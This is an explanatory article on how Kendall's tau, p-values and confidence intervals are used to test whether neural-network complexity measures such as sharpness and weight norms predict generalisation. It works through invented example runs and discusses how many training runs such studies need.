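# Testing whether complexity measures track generalisation: Kendall's tau, p-values and small numbers of training runs

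## What is being ranked, and how is Kendall's tau computed?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of labelled examples. Generalisation is how well the trained network does on other examples. Large networks can fit even randomly assigned labels, so a good fit to the training data does not by itself explain good generalisation. Researchers have therefore proposed dozens of complexity measures, which are numbers computed from a trained network and its training data. A complexity measure should be low when the network generalises well and high when it does not. To test a measure, a researcher trains a collection of networks and checks whether ranking them by the measure gives the same order as ranking them by generalisation. Kendall's tau expresses how well the two rankings agree, on a scale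 from −1 to 1.

Researchers could use a measure that passed the check to choose among trained models, to estimate performance when they have no data to spare for testing, and to improve training by adding the measure as a penalty (Mouton, 2024, *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*).

### Runs, configurations and measures

A training run is one network trained once. Before the run, the researcher sets the hyperparameters, which training does not change. They include the learning rate (the size of each step), the batch size (the number of examples used in each step), the depth and width of the network, and the strength of weight decay (which pulls the weights towards zero). A configuration is one complete choice of hyperparameters. The random seed determines what the configuration leaves to chance, mainly the starting weights and the order of the training examples,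 so two runs of one configuration with different seeds produce different networks. In an example of Mouton's, two learning rates (0.01 and 0.001) and two batch sizes (64 and 128) make four configurations; with three seeds each, they would make twelve runs. Published counts can refer to either configurations or runs. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) reports results for 27 configurations of each architecture, averaged over three seeds, so 81 runs supply 27 points per architecture.

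Sharpness, among the most studied complexity measures, is the rise in a network's training loss after a small change to its weights. The training loss measures how badly the network fits its training data. For networks that sort inputs into classes, it is nearly always the cross-entropy, which is the average, over examples, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It is close to zero when the network is confident and right. If the loss is 0.010 before the weights change and 0.060 after, the sharpness is 0.050. The intuition is that the loss forms a landscape over all possible weights, and new data shift that landscape a little. The shift should raise the loss less for a network at the bottom of a wide valley than for one at the bottom of a narrow ravine.

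The definition of sharpness leaves open which perturbation to use. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes average-case sharpness, the mean rise in loss over random perturbations of a given typical size, from worst-case sharpness, the largest rise from any perturbation within a given radius. For very small perturbations around a minimum, average-case sharpness is proportional to the trace of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss), and worst-case sharpness is proportional to its largest eigenvalue. Both measures can change when generalisation does not. In many networks, multiplying the weights of one layer by ten and dividing those of the next by ten changes the sharpness but leaves every output the same. Adaptive sharpness avoids this problem by scaling the perturbation of each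 weight to the size of that weight. A result for one of these measures therefore need not hold for another.

The other common measures are norms, inverse margins and the parameter count. A norm measures the overall size of the weights, and the simplest is the square root of the sum of their squares. The margin of a training example is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. Researchers use the inverse as the complexity measure because large margins should go with good generalisation. The parameter count is the number of weights.

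### Why researchers check only the order

Many of these measures come from theory, where they appear inside generalisation bounds. A bound is a theorem of the form "with high probability, the test loss is at most the training loss plus a term that grows with complexity". Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, set out a typical one, from the family known as PAC-Bayes:

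test loss ≤ training loss + √[ (KL + ln(2√m/δ)) / 2m ]

Here m is the number of training examples, δ is the probability that the statement fails, and the loss lies between 0 and 1. Both losses are averages over a distribution of networks around the trained one. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far that distribution is from one that the researcher fixed before looking at the data. With the simplest choices, it is the squared norm of the weights divided by twice the variance of the distribution. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the square root exceeds 1 once KL exceeds about 100,000. The bound is then vacuous, because the loss can never be greater than 1.

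Real networks overshoot by a wide margin. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) evaluates a bound of this type on twelve networks trained on CIFAR-10, with a rough stand-in for the many Hessian eigenvalues that were too numerous to compute. The complexity term came to about 7.5 million and the bound to 8.68 for every one of the twelve, to within 0.0002, although the measured gaps between test and training loss ran from roughly 0.2 to 0.6. As a number this is useless. Underneath the huge common term, however, a small part of the bound still differed from network to network, and one can at least ask whether that part sorts the networks correctly. (It did not: its rank correlation with the gap was −0.50.)

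In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) wrote that almost all bounds were vacuous on the deep learning tasks of the day. That has changed in part. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025), the earlier exceptions were mostly small networks, or networks that researchers had first compressed or randomised. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) bound the test error of an ordinary trained network on CIFAR-10 to within 8.0 percentage points, and give what they believe are the first non-vacuous bounds on CIFAR-100, the harder 100-class version. Their method doesn't use norms or sharpness. They retrain the network on parts of the data, check it on the parts left out, and add up three error rates. They also found that the features a network learns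 are much less sensitive to noise in the weights than its final layer is, which may be why it is hard to get tight bounds from weights. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) recommend treating weight-based measures as diagnostics for comparing networks rather than as guarantees, which is how most of the field uses them.

One could also test a measure by adding it to the training objective as a penalty and seeing whether test performance improves. Jiang and colleagues give two reasons why the result is hard to interpret. The penalty may make optimisation harder, in which case a failure would reflect a problem with optimisation rather than with the measure. Ordinary training also inevitably favours some solutions over others, so a penalty may do nothing because training already had the same effect. An improvement is hard to interpret too, as weight decay shows. It penalises the norm of the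 weights and often helps, yet Cheng and colleagues point out that rescaling the layers changes that norm without changing the network's behaviour. A correlation across many finished runs avoids these difficulties but has the usual limitations of correlations.

### Gap, test error or test loss

The generalisation gap, which is what the bounds concern, is the error on held-out data minus the error on the training data. Someone who wants to use the network cares about the test error itself, and the two can rank runs differently. Suppose run A has 0 per cent training error and 6 per cent test error, and run B has 4 and 8. A has the lower test error, but B has the smaller gap, 4 points against 6. A measure that ranks B as less complex than A orders the runs correctly by gap but incorrectly by test error. If every run has the same training error, the gap and the test error give the same order.

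Researchers also choose between counting mistakes and measuring loss. Cross-entropy grows without limit when a network is confident and wrong, so networks that make the same number of mistakes can have very different test losses. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* compares three optimisers, including Adam, which is widely used, and Lion, a recent alternative. Lion produced much the flattest networks, with a largest Hessian eigenvalue of 0.6 to 1.7 against 9 to 103 for the other two, so by the usual reasoning it should generalise best. Its gap between training and test loss was the widest, at 0.52 to 0.58 against 0.18 to 0.32, but its test error was no higher than Adam's. Sharpness therefore ranked the optimisers the wrong way round on the loss gap at both network widths, while eight of the nine correlations with test error had the expected sign. None of these correlations was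 distinguishable from zero, as expected with so few networks, but their direction depended on the choice of target.

Andriushchenko and colleagues rank by test error and cover the gap in an appendix. Cheng and colleagues use the gap in loss, as does *Rényi Sharpness* (2025), which proposes a new variant of sharpness and reports Kendall correlations for it. Neither choice is wrong, but a correlation with one target is not evidence about the other unless the training errors or losses are close.

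### Why runs stop at the same training loss

The usual stopping rule is meant to keep the runs' training losses close. Jiang and colleagues, who trained more than 10,000 networks, stopped each run when its training cross-entropy reached 0.01 and discarded runs that never reached it. They had noticed that when every run gets the same number of passes through the data, some optimise faster and reach a lower training loss, and the training loss alone then predicts generalisation well. Any measure that merely reflects the training loss would therefore look good. They used loss rather than training error because the error fluctuates more during training and stops distinguishing networks once it reaches zero.

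Sharpness is a measure of this risky type. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* derives that, for a correctly classified example with loss ℓ, the curvature of the cross-entropy with respect to the network's outputs lies between ℓ − ℓ²/2 and 2ℓ, so the curvature goes to zero as the loss does. Lion's networks were flat largely because Lion reached the lowest training loss, between 0.000006 and 0.00035, against 0.003 to 0.004 for Adam. Across the optimisers, the rank correlation between each sharpness statistic and training loss was between 0.82 and 0.97 in absolute value. In another set of runs, which varied the batch size and ended at training losses within about 12 per cent of each other on average, all the sharpness statistics had the expected relation to the generalisation gap.

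Stopping training too early can also distort the correlations. The same work trained fifteen small networks for 50 epochs (passes through the data) with a batch size of 32, and fifteen more with a batch size of 8192. In the first set, three curvature statistics had correlations of +0.49 to +0.60 with the gap. The large-batch runs stopped at training losses of 0.62 to 1.28, far from a good fit, and the correlations for the same statistics were −0.60 to −0.76.

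Most later studies apply a cut-off instead of an exact match. Cheng and colleagues keep runs with a training loss of at most 0.01, and Andriushchenko and colleagues, in their CIFAR-10 experiments, keep runs with at most 1 per cent training error. A cut-off removes runs that have barely trained, but it does not equalise the training losses of the rest. Lion's and Adam's networks would all pass the 0.01 threshold, though their training losses differ by a factor of ten or far more. Stopping every run at the same training loss is also approximate in practice. Jiang and colleagues had to estimate the loss from 100 random batches at a time, and the small differences that remained still had a tau of 0.15 with the generalisation gap.

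The rule also limits the result to the kinds of run that can be matched. Networks trained with data augmentation, in which the images are randomly cropped or flipped, often cannot reach a loss of 0.01, so Jiang and colleagues left augmentation out, although most practitioners use it.

### Counting pairs

Take six invented runs, all stopped at the same training loss, in order of increasing sharpness:

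| Run | Sharpness | Gap (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 5.1 |
| B | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| C | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| D | 3.1 | 7.4 |
| E | 3.8 | 6.9 |
| F | 4.6 | 8.2 |

Six runs form 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs. A pair is concordant if the sharper run also has the larger gap, and discordant if it has the smaller one. B is sharper than A but has a smaller gap, so that pair is discordant, and so is the pair D and E. The other 13 are concordant. Kendall's tau is the difference between the two counts as a share of all pairs. With C concordant and D discordant pairs among n runs,

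tau = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2] = (13 − 2)/15 = 11/15 = 0.73.

Kendall's tau equals 1 when the two orders are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and its expected value is 0 when the two quantities are independent. Maurice Kendall introduced it in 1938, though Gustav Fechner had proposed something similar for time series in 1897. Papers on neural networks often write it as a sum of products of signs, where each product is +1 for a pair that agrees and −1 for a pair that disagrees. Jiang and colleagues count every pair twice and divide by n(n − 1), while Andriushchenko and colleagues count each pair once and divide by n(n − 1)/2, which gives the same result.

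Tau has a plain reading that its scale hides. If there are no ties, every pair is either concordant or discordant, so C + D is the total number of pairs, N. The chance that a randomly chosen pair is in the right order is C/N, and

(1 + tau)/2 = (N + C − D)/2N = 2C/2N = C/N.

The fraction of pairs ordered correctly is (1 + tau)/2, which for the six runs is 13/15, or 87 per cent. A tau of 0.4 means that the measure orders only 70 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The sign-error is the fraction of pairs in the wrong order, (1 − tau)/2, which here is 2/15.

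Cheng and colleagues extend the same counting to two measures at once, sharpness and a norm. They count only pairs in which one network is lower on both measures, because theory makes no prediction about the other pairs, and report the share in which that network still has the larger generalisation gap.

### Ties

Two runs with equal values form a tied pair, which is neither concordant nor discordant. Ties are common in this field because people report accuracies to one decimal place. In *Exact information accounting for SGD methods*, twenty runs that differed only in their seed had test errors with a standard deviation of 16 images out of 10,000, or 0.16 percentage points. Rounded to a tenth of a point, twenty such runs would take only about seven different values. Some measures also produce ties by construction. For example, parameter count takes at most nine values on a grid of three depths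 and three widths, however many runs are trained.

The formula above, with all n(n − 1)/2 pairs in the denominator, is tau-a. A tied pair adds nothing to the numerator but still counts below, so with ties tau-a cannot reach 1. Kendall's later version, tau-b, corrects for this:

tau-b = (C − D) / √[(N − T₁)(N − T₂)]

where T₁ is the number of pairs tied on the measure and T₂ the number tied on the gap. Rounding the six gaps to whole per cents gives 5, 5, 6, 7, 7 and 8. Both discordant pairs have turned into ties. C is still 13 and D is now 0, so tau-a rises from 0.73 to 13/15 = 0.87 and tau-b to 13/√(15 × 13) = 0.93. The rounding has thrown information away, and the correlation has improved. Had it merged two concordant pairs instead, both versions would have fallen.

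The sign formula in the papers is tau-a, but SciPy, the Python library commonly used to compute tau, returns tau-b by default. The two are equal when there are no ties. When there are many, a reader needs to know which one a paper used. Ties also change the meaning of (1 + tau)/2, which for tau-a is the share of correctly ordered pairs plus half the share of tied pairs.

### What tau leaves out, and its two rivals

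Tau depends only on order. The discordant pair A and B, whose gaps differ by 0.4 points, counts as much as the pair B and F, whose gaps differ by 3.5. If run F had a gap of 30 per cent, tau would still be 0.73. This is useful because theory predicts that the gap should rise with the measure but seldom specifies the curve, and tau is the same whether one uses a norm, its square or its logarithm. However, a measure can get a high tau by correctly ordering pairs whose gaps barely differ, or a modest tau while reliably separating good networks from bad ones. A tau of zero does not prove independence either, because a U-shaped relation can also produce it.

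Spearman's rho replaces each value by its rank and computes an ordinary correlation between the ranks, so a run far out of place lowers rho more than one that has swapped with its neighbour. Pearson's r is the ordinary correlation between the values themselves, and measures how closely the points follow a straight line. For the six runs, rho is 0.89 and r is 0.92. Tau's lower value does not mean the relation is weaker, because when two quantities follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the expected tau is (2/π) arcsin r, which is 0.74 for r = 0.92. Pearson's r is sensitive to extreme values. If run F had a sharpness of 46 instead of 4.6, r would drop to 0.69, but tau and rho would not change.

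A complexity measure can fit the gap well with a straight line and still order the runs poorly, and the reverse can also happen. Cheng and colleagues found both cases among ResNet-18 networks (a standard image-classification design) trained on CIFAR-10. The Hessian trace together with one kind of norm explained 90 per cent of the variance of the gap in a linear fit, but ordered 15.1 per cent of the comparable pairs wrongly. With a norm that measures the size of the network's outputs, the linear fit explained only 48 per cent, but only 1.2 per cent of pairs were ordered wrongly. Small errors around a long straight line can swap neighbouring runs without much harm to the fit, and a steadily rising curve can order every run correctly without being close to a straight line.

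Studies differ in both the target and the statistic, so a figure from one seldom translates directly into a figure from another:

| Study | Target | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | gap in error | Kendall's tau |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | test error | Kendall's tau |
| *Rényi Sharpness* | gap in loss | Kendall's tau |
| Cheng and colleagues | gap in loss | share of wrongly ordered pairs, and linear fit |
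| *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* | gap in accuracy | Pearson's r |
| *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* | gap in loss, and test error | Spearman's rho |

Interpreting any of these coefficients requires three more terms. The null hypothesis is the assumption that the measure and the target have no association. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a coefficient at least as far from zero as the observed one; for the six invented runs it is about 0.056. A confounder is a third factor that affects both the measure and the target, making them rise and fall together even if neither affects the other. In these experiments the obvious candidates are the hyperparameters, which the researcher varies to make the runs differ.

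## What does the p-value test, and what can a handful of runs show?

Sharpness had a tau of 0.73 with the generalisation gap in the six invented runs. The p-value is the probability that a useless measure would do at least as well by luck. For Kendall's tau, we can find this probability by counting, without assuming anything about how sharpness or the gap is distributed.

### Counting the orderings

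Sort the runs by the complexity measure and write down the rank of each run's gap. With three runs, only six orders are possible:

| Ranks of the gaps, from the lowest measure to the highest | Discordant pairs | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 | −0.33 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | −0.33 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | −1 |

If the measure has no association with the gap, each of the six possible orders of three runs has a probability of 1/6. Tau is equally far from zero for a perfect ranking and a perfectly reversed one, so the two-sided p-value for a perfect ranking is 2/6, or 0.33.

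For n runs there are n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 equally likely orders. The p-value of a positive tau is the fraction of these orders with no more discordant pairs than the observed order, doubled to include the mirror-image orders with a negative tau.

We can count the orders by their number of discordant pairs without listing them. To do this, we add runs one at a time, from the smallest gap to the largest. The k-th run has a larger gap than the k − 1 runs already in the row, and it can go into any of k places. It creates no discordant pair at the end of the row and one more with each step towards the front, so there is exactly one way for it to add each number of discordant pairs from 0 to k − 1. Three runs have 1, 2, 2 and 1 orders with 0, 1, 2 and 3 discordant pairs respectively. Adding a fourth run gives 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 orders with exactly two discordant pairs, and the full counts for four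 runs, from zero to six discordant pairs, are 1, 3, 5, 6, 5, 3 and 1. Adding two more runs in the same way shows that six runs have 1 order with no discordant pair, 5 with one, 14 with two and 29 with three.

The invented runs had two discordant pairs. Of the 720 orders of six runs, 1 + 5 + 14 = 20 have two or fewer, and the reverse of each is equally extreme, so the p-value is 40/720 = 0.056, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. If run B had had a gap of 5.2 per cent instead of 4.7, only D and E would have been in the wrong order, and the p-value would have been 12/720 = 0.017. With three discordant pairs it would have been 98/720 = 0.136. Six runs without ties cannot give a p-value between 0.017 and 0.056, so a change of half a percentage point in one run's gap is enough to make the result significant.

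Since theory predicts that the gap rises with the measure, a researcher might count only the positive side. The one-sided p-value is then 20/720 = 0.028, so the same six runs become significant. The choice is legitimate only if the researcher makes it before seeing the data and is prepared to treat a strongly negative tau as no finding. Jiang and colleagues, for example, found a tau of −0.54 for a measure built from the largest singular values of the layers, and called this their most surprising observation. A one-sided test would not have detected it.

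### How few runs can reach significance

The same counting gives the smallest p-value that a given number of runs can produce, and the tau they need for a two-sided p-value below 0.05:

| Runs | Pairs | Possible orders | Smallest p-value | Discordant pairs allowed for p < 0.05 | Tau needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.33 | impossible | – |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 0.083 | impossible | – |
| 5 | 10 | 120 | 0.017 | 0 | 1.00 |
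| 6 | 15 | 720 | 0.003 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 7 | 21 | 5,040 | 0.0004 | 3 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 28 | 40,320 | 0.00005 | 5 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 45 | 3,628,800 | below 0.000001 | 11 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 190 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | far smaller still | 64 | 0.33 |

Three or four runs can't give a significant two-sided result at the 5% level, however good the measure is. Five runs can, but only if the measure ranks them all correctly. With ten runs, the measure must order at least 34 of the 45 pairs correctly, and with twenty, at least 126 of the 190.

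A small set of runs allows only a few possible p-values, so a test at the 0.05 level gives false positives less than 5 per cent of the time. A measure unrelated to generalisation reaches p < 0.05 only 1.7 per cent of the time with six runs, 3.1 per cent with eight and 4.7 per cent with ten.

The argument from equally likely orders requires the measure and the gap to be completely independent under the null hypothesis, which is a stronger condition than a tau of zero. It also requires the runs to be independent of one another, a condition that often fails when they share a configuration, as the next section explains. A small p-value is evidence against the two conditions taken together. It is not the probability that the measure is useless, which would also depend on how plausible the measure was beforehand.

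### The normal approximation, and when software uses it

For large n the exact count is slow, and software replaces it with a normal distribution. The variance of that distribution follows from the way of building an order just described. Under the null hypothesis, the k-th run adds a number of discordant pairs that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to k − 1. Such a number has variance (k² − 1)/12, and the contributions of different runs are independent, so the variances add up:

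variance of D = Σ (k² − 1)/12 = n(n − 1)(2n + 5)/72

Tau is 1 − 4D/[n(n − 1)], so its variance is that sum multiplied by 16/[n(n − 1)]²:

variance of tau = 2(2n + 5) / [9n(n − 1)]

D is a sum of many independent contributions, so its distribution approaches the normal curve as the number of runs, n, grows. Under the null hypothesis, the standard deviation of tau is 0.25 for ten runs, 0.16 for twenty and 0.07 for a hundred. For large n it is close to 2/(3√n).

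With few runs, the normal approximation makes the p-value too small, which overstates the evidence for a correlation. For the six invented runs, the variance is 34/270 and the standard deviation 0.355, so a tau of 0.73 lies 2.07 standard deviations from zero. This gives an approximate p-value of 0.039, compared with 0.056 from the exact count. R Documentation's *Test for Association/Correlation Between Paired Samples*, the manual page for the statistical language R, gives a real example, using a one-sided test to compare the lightness of nine lots of canned tuna with the scores of a consumer panel. The exact p-value is 0.0597 and the approximate one 0.0477. Most of the discrepancy arises because tau can take only certain values, while the normal curve is continuous. R offers a continuity correction, off by default, which shrinks C − D by 1 before computing the p-value. With it, the approximate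 value for the tuna would be 0.059.

By default, R and SciPy both use the exact count for small sets of runs without ties. R does so for fewer than 50 runs. SciPy, in version 1.9.3, does so for up to 33 runs, and for larger sets only if at most one pair of runs is discordant or at most one is concordant. Otherwise both use the normal curve. A single tie is enough to trigger the switch, however few the runs, and SciPy raises an error if a user requests the exact method for data with ties.

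Ties are common in this field because of rounding, so the switch to an approximate p-value matters. SciPy's tutorial *Kendall's tau test* uses measurements of two compounds in seven human livers, with two livers tied on each compound. The approximate p-value there differs markedly from the exact one, and the tutorial recommends a permutation test for small samples with ties. This test shuffles one of the two columns in every possible way and recomputes tau each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a tau at least as far from zero as the observed one.

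Ties can also make a result look more significant. Rounding the gaps of the six invented runs to whole per cents turned their two discordant pairs into ties and lowered the exact p-value from 0.056 to 0.011, although the networks had not changed. The rounded gaps have only 180 distinct arrangements, of which one agrees fully with the sharpness ranking and one fully reverses it, so the p-value is 2/180. SciPy's approximation, which adjusts the variance for ties, also gives 0.011. An analysis should therefore use the gaps at full precision, or at least choose the rounding before computing anything.

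### Thousands of runs and a tiny tau

With many runs the p-value has the opposite problem, because almost any tau becomes significant. Jiang and colleagues trained 2,187 configurations in their main experiment, and more than 95 per cent of the networks, about 2,100, reached the required training loss. One measure, the Fisher–Rao norm, which weights the size of the parameters by their influence on the network's predictions, had a tau of 0.078 with the generalisation gap. A tau of that size is significant with so many networks, but they described it as "essentially at chance".

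The standard deviation of tau for 2,100 independent runs is 0.0146, so a tau of 0.078 is more than five standard deviations from zero and the p-value would be about one in ten million. The description is still reasonable as a judgement of size. A tau of 0.078 means that the measure orders 53.9 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 50 per cent by chance, which is too small a difference to be useful for choosing between two networks.

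The p-value concerns whether tau is exactly zero, and with enough runs the test can detect a difference from zero that is too small to matter. With 10,000 independent runs, a tau of 0.013 would be statistically significant, although it means the two rankings agree on only 50.7 per cent of pairs. As SciPy's tutorial warns, a small p-value is not evidence of a large effect. The runs in this grid were not independent in the sense the test needs, so the figure of one in ten million is only an illustration. In a study with thousands of runs, tau is much more informative than the p-value, but in a study with six runs, tau alone is nearly uninterpretable. A confidence interval for tau is useful in both cases.

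### An interval for tau

The tau from a set of runs estimates the tau that an unlimited number of runs, chosen and trained in the same way, would give. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range computed so that, if the whole experiment were repeated many times, about 95 per cent of the ranges would contain the tau from unlimited runs.

One complication is that tau cannot exceed 1. When the true value is high, estimates have more room to fall below it than to rise above it, and an interval of equal width on both sides would be wrong. The standard remedy is a transformation that Ronald Fisher introduced for Pearson's correlation, which stretches the scale near 1 and −1:

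ζ = ½ ln[(1 + tau)/(1 − tau)]

On the stretched scale, the estimates spread roughly evenly and by nearly the same amount whatever the true value. Fieller, Hartley and Pearson found in 1957 that, for Kendall's tau, the variance of ζ is about 0.437/(n − 4). A 95 per cent interval is therefore ζ ± 1.96 √[0.437/(n − 4)], and the inverse formula, tau = (e^{2ζ} − 1)/(e^{2ζ} + 1), converts its ends back to tau.

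Take a tau of 0.5, for which ζ is 0.549. With ten runs the square root is 0.270, so the interval for ζ runs from 0.020 to 1.078, and the interval for tau from 0.02 to 0.79. The measure might therefore order anywhere from 51 to 90 per cent of pairs correctly. With thirty runs the interval for tau is 0.29 to 0.67, and with a hundred it is 0.39 to 0.59. Ten runs are enough to suggest that the association is positive, but they give almost no information about whether it is useful.

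Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, report that the variance formula is accurate for taus between −0.8 and 0.8. It assumes that the two quantities follow a joint normal distribution, or would do so after some order-preserving change of scale, such as taking logarithms. They also cite Long and Cliff (1997), who found that the interval works reasonably well with more than ten observations. With fewer, it can mislead. For the six invented runs, the interval goes from 0.02 to 0.95, which excludes zero, but the exact test, which is more trustworthy with so few runs, gives a p-value of 0.056 and does not reject zero at the same level.

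The assumption about the joint distribution may not hold in this field. A grid with three depths may produce three separate clumps of networks, and no change of scale would make their distribution normal. The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, and when they are not, the true interval is usually wider.

Papers on complexity measures seldom report a confidence interval for tau, perhaps partly because the common tools do not supply one. R's `cor.test` returns an interval only for Pearson's correlation, and SciPy's `kendalltau` returns only tau and a p-value. However, a reader can calculate an interval for any published result from tau and n alone.

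### How many runs to plan for

A researcher can plan a study to detect an association or to measure it. Detection depends on power, the probability that the test gives a significant result when the true tau has a particular value. Measurement depends on how wide an interval the researcher will accept. Bonett and Wright took up measurement. For a desired width w and a planning value for tau, their starting formula for a 95 per cent interval is

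n = 4 × 0.437 × (1 − tau²)² × (1.96/w)² + 4

and a further step corrects the result by comparing the width that this n would actually produce with the width desired. The table sets their numbers beside the approximate number of runs for 80 per cent power, which follows from the same Fisher transformation:

| True tau | Interval 0.3 wide | Interval 0.2 wide | Interval 0.1 wide | 80 per cent power |
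|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77 | 168 | 661 | about 345 |
| 0.3 | 65 | 143 | 560 | about 40 |
| 0.5 | 46 | 99 | 382 | about 16 |
| 0.7 | 24 | 49 | 180 | about 9 |

Sixteen runs will usually detect a true tau of 0.5. But if the estimate is 0.5, the confidence interval is 0.17 to 0.73, which covers both a weak measure and a good one. Estimating tau to within about 0.1 takes a hundred runs. The width of the interval shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes roughly four times as many.

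An independent rule of thumb gives similar numbers. MRC CBU's *Table of sample sizes required for tests*, from a brain-research unit in Cambridge, cites Dunlap and Myers's rule that 8/r² observations give at least 80 per cent power for a Pearson correlation r. For normally distributed quantities, a tau of 0.5 corresponds to an r of 0.71, so r² is 0.5 and the rule gives 16 runs. The table itself uses 90 per cent power, which raises the requirement to about 20 runs for a tau of 0.5 and about 52 for 0.3.

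Kendall's tau needs almost as many observations as Pearson's r to estimate an equally strong relation with the same confidence interval width. In Bonett and Wright's tables, a width of 0.2 takes 99 observations for a tau of 0.5 and 105 for the equivalent r of about 0.7. An r of 0.5 takes 219, but it describes a much weaker relation than a tau of 0.5. A planning value from a study that reported a different coefficient therefore needs to be converted first.

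Planning also needs a realistic guess at the true tau, because the number of runs required, n, depends heavily on it. Bonett and Wright suggest taking a range of plausible values and computing n at both ends. The smallest plausible tau gives the largest n. Using the highest tau in the literature gives the smallest n, but that tau is probably too high.

### Why significant results from few runs overstate tau

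Suppose the true tau of some sharpness measure is 0.3, and many groups test it with ten independent runs each. According to the table of critical values, a positive tau is significant only if it is at least 0.51. Any group that reports a significant positive tau therefore overestimates it by at least 70 per cent, while groups whose estimates are close to 0.3 report no significant correlation.

The Fisher transformation gives approximate figures for how often this happens and how large the exaggeration is:

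| Independent runs | Smallest significant tau | Chance of a significant result if the true tau is 0.3 | Average tau among the significant results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 | about 20 per cent | about 0.6 |
| 30 | 0.26 | about 65 per cent | about 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.13 | over 99 per cent | 0.30 |

With ten runs, the significant estimates of tau average twice the true value. In those results, a measure that orders 65 per cent of pairs correctly appears to order about 80 per cent correctly. With a hundred runs, nearly every result is significant, so keeping only the significant ones removes almost nothing and the exaggeration disappears.

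This bias can arise without misconduct or a faulty test. Each group computed its tau correctly, and the estimates from all the groups are centred close to 0.3. The bias appears when journals publish, readers notice or researchers write up only the significant estimates. The same selection happens within one study when a researcher computes many measures and reports the best, which a later section covers. Someone who follows up a striking tau from a small study should therefore expect a lower one, even if the association is real and the replication is flawless.

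A significant tau from six or eight runs is better evidence of the association's sign than of its strength. With six runs and no ties, the only significant positive values are 0.87 and 1.00, so a significant positive tau must be at least 0.87 even if the true association is weaker.

### What a large p-value does not show

A p-value above 0.05 does not show that a complexity measure is unrelated to generalisation, though it is often reported that way, as in "sharpness does not correlate with generalisation". According to SciPy's tutorial, the test can provide evidence against the null hypothesis but never for it. With only four runs, even a perfect ranking has a p-value of 0.083, and a perfect ranking is no reason to conclude that the measure is unrelated to the generalisation gap.

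Less extreme cases lead to the same mistake. Twelve runs with 40 concordant and 26 discordant pairs have a tau of 0.21 and a p-value of about 0.38. The 95 per cent interval for tau is −0.24 to 0.59. These data are consistent with a useless measure, and also with one whose true tau is 0.5, which would be better than most measures in the literature. The p-value depends as much on the small number of runs as on the measure.

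The same applies to results that appear to count against a measure. The bound in *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* had a Spearman correlation of −0.50 with the gap across twelve networks, which gives a p-value of about 0.10. This result doesn't support using the bound to rank networks, but it also doesn't establish that the bound ranks them backwards.

To show that a measure has little or no association with the gap, a researcher first decides what would count as negligible, say a tau between −0.1 and 0.1, which means ordering between 45 and 55 per cent of pairs correctly. The whole interval around the observed tau must then fall inside that range. This would take about 170 independent runs even if the observed tau were exactly zero, and more in practice because estimates seldom land exactly on zero. Showing that a strong measure works takes far fewer runs, since about 16 are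 enough to detect a tau of 0.5 four times out of five.

Two results can also be consistent with each other when only one is significant. If two groups use ten runs each, and one finds a significant tau of 0.55 while the other finds a non-significant 0.40, their confidence intervals overlap almost entirely. Checking whether two correlations differ requires a separate test.

### A recent case without intervals

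Large grids still need an interval, as one recent paper illustrates. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) propose a complexity measure based on the minimum description length principle, which says that the best model is the one that gives the shortest encoding of the data, including the description of the model itself. They divide the training set into about 40 blocks of growing size, train the network on the blocks so far, and record how many bits it would take to encode the labels of the next block using the network's predictions. Their measure, the prequential regret, is the total over all blocks minus the bits needed to encode the same labels with the final network. It measures the extra bits needed because the network was still learning.

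The regret uses only training data, but it includes the loss on each block before the network has trained on it, so it contains something close to a running test loss. This makes a strong correlation with the generalisation gap less surprising than it would be for sharpness, which is measured only on data the network has already fitted.

The experiments used 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 99 trained on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the regret had a tau of 0.680 with the gap in loss and 0.687 with the gap in error, and a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with each. In every comparison, the regret had higher correlations than six quantities based on mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The figures for those six came from an earlier published study that used the same grid of hyperparameters and seeds.

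Yang and colleagues report no confidence interval for any of these correlations. Their paper includes the submission checklist for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and they answer "No" to the item on error bars or other information on statistical significance. They explain that the correlations cover the whole grid, that scatter plots display the individual networks, and that the variability due to architecture, weight decay, dropout, batch size and seed is already visible "in the spread of points entering the correlation".

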